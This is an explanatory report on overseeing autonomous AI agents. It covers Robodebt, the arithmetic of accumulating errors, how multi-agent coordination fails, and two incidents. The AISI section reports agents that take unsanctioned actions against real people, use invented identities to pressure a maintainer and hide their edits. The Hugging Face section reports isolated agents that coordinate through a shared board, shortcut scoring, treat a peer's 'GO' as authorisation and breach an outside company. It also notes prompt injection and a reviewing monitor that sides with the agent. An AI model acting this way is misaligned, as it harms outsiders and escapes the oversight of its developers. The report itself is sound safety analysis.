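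A 53-page standard requires users to check an agent's output and warns them about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or document. Outside agents can also threaten government systems. Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents* mentions that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal.

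IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually and monitoring them continuously after deployment. Japan's trial and Britain's pilots fit that advice. The Emirates' Ministry of Cabinet Affairs also plans a pilot stage, but must complete both the pilot and the full rollout within two years.

### Robodebt

These programmes are all too new to show how a government responds when an automated system wrongs hundreds of thousands of people, but Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, does. Robodebt applied a fixed rule, with no planning or language model, so it was not an AI agent.

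The Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. A computer compared the income that people had reported while on benefits with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave a total for the year. The scheme filled the gap with income averaging:

assumed income per fortnight = income for the year / 26

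Suppose a woman is out of work from July to December and receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight. In January she finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, and she stops claiming. Over the 13 fortnights to the end of June she earns $26,000. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100.

A woman who earns $26,000 in a year, but nothing during the 13 fortnights when she receives unemployment benefit, owes nothing if she reports her income correctly. Averaging spreads the $26,000 over all 26 fortnights and assigns her $1,000 in each, including those when she had no job. On that assumption, her benefit should have been $450 lower each fortnight, so the scheme would claim 13 × $450 = $5,850 from her. Averaging is reliable for someone who earns the same amount all year, but people often claim unemployment benefit precisely because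 their income has changed.

The government had matched data in this way before, but according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, Robodebt differed because it lacked human oversight. An expert who wrote a report for the later inquiry explains in Austaxpolicy that the scheme reduced human investigation of discrepancies and calculated many overpayments automatically. The scheme based debts on mismatches that should have prompted someone to check payslips.

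The scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reports, or roughly $4,000 each. The New Daily (2023) gives a smaller figure, more than $750 million from 381,000 people, because it counts money that the government recovered. Mothers told the inquiry about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

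*Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary from Australia's banking regulator, APRA, recounts that the scheme already faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Several oversight bodies held inquiries, and a tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions repeatedly rejected income averaging. But each tribunal decision settled only one person's debt, and the department kept using the method for everyone else. It stopped raising debts solely on averaged income in November 2019, after a victim, Deanna Amato, brought a test case in the Federal Court. The government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement with victims the following year.

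A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, investigated Robodebt from 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former judge. Its *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* concludes that averaging, as the scheme used it, did not produce accurate results. Holmes called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she writes that she had expected to find out how such an unreliable method became government policy, and was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public. Her report also criticises the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). People might have expected both offices to protect them.

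An AI agent might have handled the woman's case better by asking for her payslips or noticing that her job began in January. It might also have made different mistakes with different people, which lawyers would have found harder to challenge together than one faulty calculation. Robodebt is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of agents, but much stronger evidence about governments, because the government kept an automated system running for years after people had pointed out its central error. Requiring a clerk's approval would not have been enough, because a clerk with instructions to accept averaged income would have approved the $5,850 too.

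### Reasons and appeals

Unlike a shop's customers, people on benefits cannot go elsewhere if they distrust a welfare office's AI agent, and the office can take money from them without their consent. In many countries, the law therefore requires public bodies to give reasons for such decisions and gives people a right to appeal, while data-protection law limits some decisions that a machine makes alone.

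An explanation of a decision is useful only if it lets the person affected find a mistake. A letter that says "our records show you were overpaid $5,850" gives the recipient almost nothing to check. If it said "we assumed that you earned $1,000 in each fortnight from July to December", a recipient who had earned different amounts would see the error at once. Any system that applies fixed rules can be designed to include such a sentence.

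AI agents can make administrative decisions harder to review, because a language model can write a plausible justification for a decision it reached in some other way. A public agency can guard against this by recording, at the time of the decision, which facts and which legal rule the agent used, and by using ordinary code for any calculations. An official who hears an appeal can then check the facts, the rule and the calculations. If the record contains only the agent's closing summary, the official has to start the case again.

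Appeals also depend on people's time and confidence. Someone disproving an averaged income may need years-old payslips from an employer that no longer exists. According to The New Daily, almost 200,000 people spent years fighting to clear debts they did not owe. Others pay because they assume the government's figures are right.

Successful appeals are a poor measure of an agent's accuracy because they reveal only some of its errors. Suppose an agency issues 10,000 debts, of which 1,000 are wrong, and one in ten of the people with a wrong debt appeals and wins. The agency sees 100 successful appeals and may conclude that 1% of its decisions are wrong, when the true rate is 10%. Checking a random sample would give a better estimate, as long as the reviewers look at original evidence such as payslips. When an appeal succeeds, the agency also needs to search for other cases with the same fault,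 so that others affected don't each have to find it themselves.

### What agents could improve

The existing system also leaves people without help. Some British government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and research suggests that GOV.UK Chat could answer up to half of callers' questions, according to *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, a press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Answering even a fraction of those questions would shorten the queue for people who need a member of staff. Some pilot users wanted an adviser who could see their personal details, which the chatbot could not. The Government Digital Service is working on a way to transfer these users to an adviser.

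People also miss out on support because they don't know it exists or give up on the form. DSIT estimates that government-funded childcare can save parents up to £8,000. An agent with permission to use a family's records could identify that the parents qualify and prepare the claim, whereas a chatbot has to wait for them to ask. With better rules, the data that Robodebt used to look for debts could help find people who receive too little.

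Consistency is a more doubtful advantage. Two officials may decide identical cases differently, and shared written procedures could reduce such differences. But the agents in the Beer Game experiments varied their orders even in identical situations. Robodebt applied the same rule to everyone, so its mistake affected everyone whose income varied in a way the rule mishandled.

Agents are easier to justify for decisions that grant something than for those that refuse it or demand money. If an agent wrongly renews a trade licence, the authority can usually correct the record, but a family wrongly charged with a debt may lose its rent money before anyone hears the appeal. An agency could therefore let an agent approve clear claims and send every proposed refusal or debt to an official with the evidence. Wrong approvals still need attention where money is involved, because if an agent leaves a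 partner's part-time wages off a benefit claim, the family may receive too much for a year and then have to repay it.

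## Why more autonomy calls for more oversight

Financial regulators want closer oversight of more autonomous agents, and both Utah and Aurora give an agent more freedom only after collecting evidence on how it performs. The argument behind this approach has five premises:

1. Errors accumulate over a long series of actions.
2. An agent that chooses its own steps may choose ones its user would have rejected.
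3. The more an agent can reach, the more damage one error or one malicious instruction can do.
4. When people make fewer of the decisions, they discover mistakes later.
5. An agent may pursue aims that its users did not intend.

Not all five premises apply to every agent, and they call for different remedies, so a deployer needs to know which ones apply before deciding what oversight to add.

### How errors accumulate

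An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting all 100 steps of a job right, assuming errors occur independently. If any wrong step spoils the result, the agent fails at nearly two jobs in three, even though anyone who watched a few steps would think it almost flawless.

Now add a reviewer who checks the work after every ten steps. A ten-step segment contains an error with probability 1 − 0.99^10, about 9.6%. If the reviewer catches and repairs a share c of the faulty segments, the whole job succeeds with probability

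P = [1 − (1 − c) × (1 − 0.99^10)]^10

A reviewer who catches 80% of the faulty segments raises the success rate from 37% to 82%, and one who catches 30% raises it to 50%. The same reasoning applies to other arrangements.

| Agent's accuracy per step | Reviews per job | Share of faults that reviews catch | Chance of a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | – | 37% |
| 99% | 10 | 30% | 50% |
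| 99% | 10 | 80% | 82% |
| 99% | 100 | 30% | 50% |
| 99% | 100 | 80% | 82% |
| 99.9% | None | – | 90% |

If the reviewer stays equally attentive, reviewing an agent's work after every step instead of after every tenth barely changes the result, though she finds errors sooner and has less work to redo. But people rarely stay attentive through 100 routine checks. A reviewer who catches 80% of faults in ten careful reviews but 30% in a hundred hurried ones would do better to review less often.

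The calculation also assumes that a repair never makes things worse. In Google's trial of a diagnostic agent, the reviewing doctors' edits harmed the diagnosis about three times as often as they improved it.

Errors accumulate like this only when later steps depend on earlier ones. METR makes the same distinction in its tests, which count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. An agent that copies figures from 1,000 invoices and gets 1% of them wrong leaves ten bad entries and 990 good ones. Length matters much less in copying invoices than in debugging, where each fix depends on the one before.

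### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

Agents correct some of their own mistakes, for example when a programming agent runs a test, sees it fail and rewrites the code. If the agent in the earlier example repaired half its errors, its success rate without a reviewer would rise from 37% to 61%. Real errors also cluster instead of occurring independently, because an agent that has misread a delivery date will get several later steps wrong. At a given error rate per step, clustering leaves more jobs free of errors but puts more errors in the rest.

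A simple model of how success falls with task length comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. It assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The chance of success on a task of human length t is then

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is the agent's 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

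Under the model, the horizon at success rate p is h × ln(p) / ln(0.5), where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours could therefore handle tasks of about 3 hours 13 minutes at 80% reliability, but only about 9 minutes at 99%.

Ord found that this fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Newer models fit less well. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, so its 80% horizon should be nearly 4 hours, but METR measured about 1 hour 10 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, so its 80% horizon should be at least 5 hours. Naam puts it at 4 hours, though the model's 50% figure is unreliable.

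In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the assumption of a constant rate. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him that failure becomes less likely as a task goes on. Hamilton used a more general curve, the Weibull distribution:

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale. When k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and when k is below 1, it falls over time. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6. With that value, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, and the agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon can complete tasks that take a human about half a minute with 99% reliability. METR's curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer than the Weibull curve does. Ord concludes that the 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, even though much useful work requires that level of reliability.

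People's success rate falls more slowly with task length than agents' does, with a k of about 0.37. In METR's data, people succeeded half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours, where a constant failure rate would predict 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, but that is the model's value for six hours.) This may be because people are better at recovering from earlier mistakes, or because the figures combine people of different ability.

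The same problem affects the figures for agents. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a time-horizon curve cannot show whether the failure rate changes within a task, because tasks also differ from one another. For example, an agent might face equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, with a constant failure rate for each kind. On one-hour tasks, it succeeds at 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. On two-hour tasks, the rates are 81% and 1%, or 41% overall, whereas a single constant failure rate for all tasks would have given 25%. The agent therefore seems to become more reliable as a task goes on, even though its failure rate is constant within every task.

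Running the same task twice can help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two one-hour runs are as risky as one two-hour run, and either option succeeds in 41% of cases here. If the rate rises during a task, the single long run is riskier. Zhao found signs of a rising rate for five leading models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The test also relies on several assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and the apparent rise could be due only to human time being a loose measure of difficulty.

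Success on OpenAI's own research tasks also declines slowly, from 46% on tasks of two to four hours to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the agents had failed at a constant rate per hour, the second figure would have been about 21%. Again, the agents may have recovered from mistakes, or many of the longer tasks may have suited them.

This research does not yet show whether a supervisor should concentrate on the start of a job or the end, so it makes more sense to place reviews before steps that are hard to undo. Running the agent again and comparing the results is a weak check, because two runs that agree may both be wrong. Zhao cites an analysis in which an agent's runs of the same METR task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

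### Choices the user left open

An agent can carry out every step correctly and still do the wrong thing. This goal-plan-execution gap arises because a short request leaves many choices to the agent. If a job involves ten such choices, and each has a 95% chance of matching what the user would have chosen, all ten will match in only about 60% of jobs. Software tests will miss most of the jobs with a mismatch, because the program itself has worked correctly.

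Passi and Singh observed this in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on routine research tasks, like calculating a statistic or drawing a plot. Staff examine the results, traces and logs. Some tasks that looked complete turned out to rely on a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference.

The primer distinguishes a scientific method, an agreed procedure that other researchers can check, from an agent's "working", the route it improvises. A plot can look right even if the agent dropped half the measurements to produce it. A biologist who sees only the plot cannot tell, so somebody has to examine the working as well.

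People also leave choices open when they hire a contractor, but they don't need to supervise him constantly, because a contractor who has worked for a client before usually knows what she cares about and can ask. The difficulty with agents is partly that they lack this context, which users can supply by writing better instructions or reading the agent's plan before it starts. Reading a plan takes little time, but it cannot cover choices that arise later. The furniture shop's agent had no reason to consider a £40 surcharge until it found that the usual haulier was full.

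### How much damage one error can do

The more an agent can access, the more harm each error does. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that when the *Wall Street Journal* tested Anthropic's shop agent, the agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The paper calls the losses trivial, which is fair because the agent ran a vending machine. Persuasive customers could sway the agent, and the same weakness would be serious in one that buys for a hospital.

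A more reliable agent can be more dangerous if its mistakes are larger. An agent that makes a £10 mistake in one job out of 100 loses an average of 10p a job. One that makes a £5,000 mistake in one job out of 1,000 loses an average of £5 a job, fifty times as much, even though it makes mistakes a tenth as often.

When somebody is trying to misuse an agent, the deployer has to consider how much harm the worst permitted action could do, not just how the agent performs on average. A fraudster who can slip an instruction into a document will aim for the most damaging action the agent can take. An agent that accidentally errs once in a million jobs may still do serious harm the first time it obeys such an instruction.

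Strictly speaking, this is an argument for limiting an agent's access, however autonomous it is. But autonomy and access tend to grow together. To finish a long job unattended, an agent needs the passwords, budgets and permissions that a person would otherwise supply one at a time.

### Later discovery

People who do a job by hand also check it, often without meaning to. A clerk who types an address may notice that the town doesn't match the street. When an agent takes over the typing, that check is lost unless somebody replaces it.

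In the 100-step job, an error at a random point goes unreviewed for about five steps if someone checks every ten steps. If someone checks only the finished result, it goes unreviewed for about 50, and the agent may have built on it in every one of them. Speed makes the delay more harmful. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, a check at the end of each day covers what used to be a week's work.

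However, errors do not have to take longer to discover as autonomy grows. Software can compare every payment with every invoice within seconds, far faster than a clerk. An agent's trace can also make the cause of an error easier to find than a clerk's memory would. Discovery takes longer when an organisation removes the people who noticed errors and adds no other checks.

### Unsanctioned actions in British tests

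The most worrying premise is that an agent may act on aims its users never intended. Some of the clearest evidence comes from the *Incident Report* of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models. It describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, in which agents built on seven models had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. To measure the models' full abilities, AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block misuse.

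In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

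Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. Later agents found and reused accounts and material it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI also tested these models in configurations that the public cannot get. The 8% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often agents' jobs end this way.

The agents' ultimate aim was to solve the challenge, as AISI had instructed, but nobody intended the means they used. In a number of runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, and no instruction told it to leave outsiders alone. These problems do not fully explain the behavior, because in some runs an agent acted this way even though it had the instructions it needed for the intended solution.

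AISI does not yet know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people and when it thought the exercise was fictional. If it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, clearer instructions might be enough to prevent similar behavior. If it knew he was real, a deployer has to assume that it might ignore those instructions too. The tests are therefore strong evidence that agents can pursue a goal by unacceptable means and try to hide it, but weaker evidence that they develop goals of their own.

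The activity began on 25 July, but AISI didn't notice it until 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour. They could have done so at any time in the previous three days, but nobody was watching the runs live.

### Whether a good record justifies less oversight

One objection is that an agent should get less oversight as it proves reliable, however autonomous it is. The arithmetic supports this. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time and works alone finishes more jobs correctly than a 99% agent with a good reviewer. Human review also catches fewer errors as agents improve. If an agent gets 99% of its steps right, a reviewer who checks after every ten steps finds a faulty segment about once in ten reviews. At 99.9%, that falls to about once in a hundred. Passi and Singh point out that very reliable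 agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent.

An agent's reliability is hard to prove because a clean record, like Aurora's mileage, cannot rule out rare failures. Even after a thousand jobs without a serious failure, an agent could still have about 30 in the next 10,000. That rate may be acceptable for furniture deliveries but not for payments that nobody can recover. The record also applies only to similar work, so a new model, tool or kind of customer can make it misleading. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when their work was judged as a whole rather than by automatic tests.

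An agent's track record is useful evidence only if somebody checked its earlier jobs. An organisation can reasonably reduce oversight as this evidence accumulates, for example by widening the agent's permissions step by step, but if it stops checking altogether, it also stops collecting evidence.

### Whether checking destroys the value of delegation

A more practical objection is that supervision uses up the time an agent saves. Passi and Singh accept that agents lose much of their value if users have to review every action. How much they lose depends on how long checking takes. If a task takes a person T minutes, checking the agent's work takes r minutes, and the agent succeeds with probability p, then a person who redoes every failed task spends on average

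r + (1 − p) × T

minutes per task. Delegation saves time as long as r is less than p × T. At OpenAI's 46% success rate, a three-hour research task is worth delegating if the check takes less than about 83 minutes. This assumes that the checker recognises every failure and has to start again from nothing when she finds one.

OpenAI's researchers value agents highly even though more than half of such tasks still need a person. OpenAI reports that when asked what they would give up to keep coding agents for three months, their median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The company sells these agents, and people tend to be generous in hypothetical trades, but the answers still suggest that checking the agents' work doesn't cancel out the benefit.

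Research code is comparatively easy to check. According to Newsroom America, training by reward has improved models most in coding and mathematics, where software can verify an answer, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear. In METR's November 2026 tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Agents are therefore often weakest at the work that takes longest to check, and a deployer may do better to leave such work to people than to delegate it and supervise closely.

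The objection is a good reason not to review every action. It applies less to a spending cap or a restricted set of tools, which takes time to set up but takes no human time per action afterwards.

### Whether to build fully autonomous agents at all

The premises can also lead to the stricter conclusion that nobody should build a fully autonomous agent. Passi and Singh do not call for a ban, but they hold that human oversight will always be necessary because failure is a normal part of how agents work. Better agents will fail less often, but they will still fail. If an agent could do unlimited damage and nobody could stop it, even a tiny failure rate would be too high, and no amount of testing could show that the rate was zero.

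The effect of a ban on "fully autonomous" agents depends on how the term is defined. If it covers every agent that acts without approval, the ban would rule out Aurora's driverless trucks and harmless programs that run in sealed environments. A ban on agents that nobody can stop would affect almost no product now on sale. Even at the highest level of the user-role scale, the observer can shut the agent down.

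The case against full autonomy is strongest for agents that can expand their own access, work where nobody can reach them, or cause irreversible harm. Developers should have to prove that full autonomy is justified for these agents, and it is hard to see what evidence would be enough today. But an off switch alone is a low standard, which AISI met throughout its tests.

### What more oversight can mean

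The aim of oversight is best described as assurance, meaning well-founded confidence that an agent's mistakes will be rare, small or quickly repaired. Sources of assurance include human approvals, tests before deployment, limits on what the agent can reach, and software that checks its work. Relying on approvals alone would mean requiring more of them as autonomy increases, even though people do them badly and they take away the benefit of autonomy.

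Several imperfect checks can replace one very good one. In the 100-step job, if an automatic test catches 60% of faulty segments and a person then catches half of the rest, together they find 80%, and the job succeeds 82% of the time. This works only if the two checks miss different faults, unlike in Anthropic's shop, where the second agent shared too many of the first one's blind spots.

AISI has taken this approach. It is adding detailed network controls to its cyber exercises, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that a task can be solved in the intended way. It also wants evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to do more than it is allowed to, so that containment does not depend on the model's choices. These measures do not require a person to approve each step.

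Agents that adapt as they work must also be reassessed after deployment, because their risks can change. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the European Union's AI Act for assuming that a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is deployed.

A clerk who approves forty of an AI agent's supplier payments a day is likely to miss the one with a fraudster's bank details. The company could instead use software to hold any payment to an account that has changed since the last invoice, cap the day's total, and send her only the exceptions. She might see two or three on most days and have time to phone each supplier on a number she already has. The agent would then make more payments without her approval, and fraud would be harder to commit.

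## How agents coordinate, and how errors spread between them

Deployers often split a job among several agents, which can then specialise or work in parallel. IMDA points out that each agent can also have its own narrow set of tools and permissions. In an accounts department, for example, one agent could read suppliers' invoices and another make the payments. A fraudster who hides an instruction in an invoice would then reach only the reading agent, which cannot make payments. But the split gives no protection if the reading agent passes on false bank details and the paying agent accepts them.

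### Three arrangements

Agents can work one after another, under a supervising agent, or as a group that passes tasks among its members. Suppose the furniture shop uses three agents to handle complaints about damaged goods.

In a sequence, each agent's output becomes the next one's input. The first agent reads the customer's message and summarizes it, the second chooses a remedy based on the summary, and the third orders a replacement and e-mails the customer. A person can easily inspect the work at these handoffs because the shop knows in advance where they are. But a handoff contains only what the previous agent passed on. If the first agent leaves out that the customer needs the table by Friday, neither the second agent nor a person who reads only the summary will know.

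In a supervisor arrangement, one agent divides up the job and calls specialist agents much as it would call a tool, sending them instructions and receiving their results. A person can follow the job's outline in the supervisor's trace, but each specialist's steps are in a separate trace, and the supervisor may leave out of its final answer any uncertainty that a specialist reported. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that when separate components plan, carry out and evaluate the work, their interaction can obscure critical information before anyone sees an output.

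In a group, or swarm, agents work at the same time and hand tasks to each other when needed, either directly or through shared memory such as a list of open complaints. Nobody fixes the order of the handoffs in advance, and there may be no agent that keeps track of the whole job. A person therefore needs a shared log to follow the work, and an approval checkpoint has to depend on the action, such as any refund, rather than the stage of the work.

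IMDA considers sequences suitable for well-defined tasks and swarms suitable for open-ended ones, such as pursuing several lines of inquiry. It also notes that some tasks need a mixture.

The Model Context Protocol standardises how an agent finds out which tools a program offers, what inputs each tool needs, and how to request and receive a result. The Agent2Agent Protocol standardises how agents describe their abilities to each other, pass on tasks and report results, even if different companies built them. Both protocols set the format of messages but don't check whether the contents are true, so a correctly formatted message can still contain the wrong delivery date.

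### Ways in which coordination fails

The best-known classification of these failures comes from Cemri and colleagues (2025). An early version of their study covered 150 tasks on five open-source systems, and expert annotators identified 14 kinds of failure, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The later dataset contains 1,642 traces from seven systems, with labels from a language model, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives shares from an analysis of just over 200 traces:

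| Group of failures | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 42% | An agent ignores its instructions or keeps repeating a step |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | An agent doesn't ask about an ambiguity or ignores another agent's input |
| Checking the result | 21% | An agent stops too early or approves a wrong result |

These are shares of failures, so they do not show how often such systems fail. The exact figures are also somewhat uncertain, because *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models can disagree about why the same run failed. Many of the failures in the largest group could also happen to an agent working alone.

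*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly designed organisation. Newer models may ask for missing details more often, but an agent that is never told a customer has a deadline has no reason to ask about it.

Agents often lack information because they didn't ask for it. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to its own agents. The agents went ahead despite an ambiguity in 6.8% of cases and withheld relevant information in 0.8%. A deployer with a similar system might gain more by making agents ask questions than by making them share everything they know.

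A false result can also pass from one agent to the next. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of agents that had to estimate probabilities. In one sequence of agents, the later ones settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. In another team, agents criticised each other's estimates, and the pressure to agree eliminated a correct minority view. These individual cases cannot show how common such failures are, but the second is a reason not to assume that more reviewers will catch more errors.

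Two agents can also carry out the same action. If both see an open complaint on the shop's list, the customer may receive two replacement tables. The shop can prevent this by assigning each complaint to one agent and giving its replacement order a unique number, so that the ordering software rejects a second request with the same number.

Agents with different goals can come into conflict. IMDA gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while another agent blocks refunds above a certain amount to protect revenue. Both follow their instructions, but the company breaks its promise to the customer. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that when agents represent different parties, an act can be loyal to one party and a failure for another. For example, a haulier's agent that doesn't reveal its lowest price to the shop's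 agent may be doing its job well.

The opposite problem is collusion, in which agents that should compete start to cooperate, as trading programs have done in simulations.

Finally, copies of one model may make the same errors, as the two agents in Anthropic's shop did. Suppose three copies vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If half of each copy's errors come from a weakness that all three share, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time. If they share all their errors, voting does not help.

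### Why watching each agent is not enough

A group of 1,200 agents has 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 possible pairs, and the agents in any pair could pass on errors or interfere with each other. Nobody can check that many pairs one by one. Watching the channels that agents share is more practical, but someone who spent 30 seconds on each of 70,000 messages would still need about 583 hours, or more than 14 working weeks.

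Steps that are acceptable individually can also cause harm in combination. Suppose one of the furniture shop's agents notes when customers will be away, to avoid failed deliveries. A second agent adds their addresses to a planning sheet, and a third sends the sheet to an outside haulier. Each agent has followed its instructions, but the haulier now has a list of homes and the dates they will be empty. A reviewer who looked at each agent separately might approve all three. Someone has to check the finished sheet, or the shop needs a rule that no outgoing message may include both a customer's address and when they will be away.

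*The Ineliminable Anchor* argues that accidents in automated systems in general can arise from interactions between components even when every component works as designed. *MAESTRO* reports that faulty runs in multi-agent systems often finish without an error message, so a supervisor cannot rely on error messages to detect them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other organised an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote it after six days at OpenAI's offices.

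OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with a set of tasks called ExploitGym, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure those abilities in full. Tens of thousands of agents ran at the same time, each with its own task. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack used an internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked in separate sandboxes but shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and some discovered they could leave each other messages there.

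The main message board began on 8 July. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among them, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents found a way to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. But they wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

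METR found a considerable division of labour among the agents. One agent with a large budget sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, nine had received work that originated with that agent. Agents also adopted rules for shared resources, such as "HOLD" to make others wait and "VETO" to block a plan. The rules worked unevenly, and some agents overwrote each other's work. One agent announced a countdown before it replaced a missing file, which gave the file's owner a chance to object. Another allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and then went ahead.

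Goals spread between agents the same way false results do. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated because its instructions did not cover an attack on an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation, although no person had authorised the attack. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in.

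The agents reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems, obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. An OpenAI technical report shows that the company had several chances to notice the problem earlier.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | None |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents getting internet access they should not have | The leaders who handle the July outage remain unaware of the board's significance |
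| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advise that the run does not have to stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy traffic from agents puts the package service out of action | OpenAI rebuilds the service, which erases the board, and resumes testing |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new board and attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face locks them out on 13 July |
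| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion | OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–21 July | An alert reports unusual account activity at OpenAI | OpenAI stops the tests, links its agents to the attack and discloses this publicly |

The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

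OpenAI shut down the research model and isolated its test systems more strictly from the internet and from each other. It now requires automated monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever it trains or tests tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After an alert of the highest severity, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stop when a task is impossible. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying this incident, and future incidents may be different.

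Shared errors were also a problem in the investigation itself. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although some of the agents under investigation used the same model. The reviewing model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The first reviewing agent did not clearly state that this was deceptive. A second reviewing agent suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

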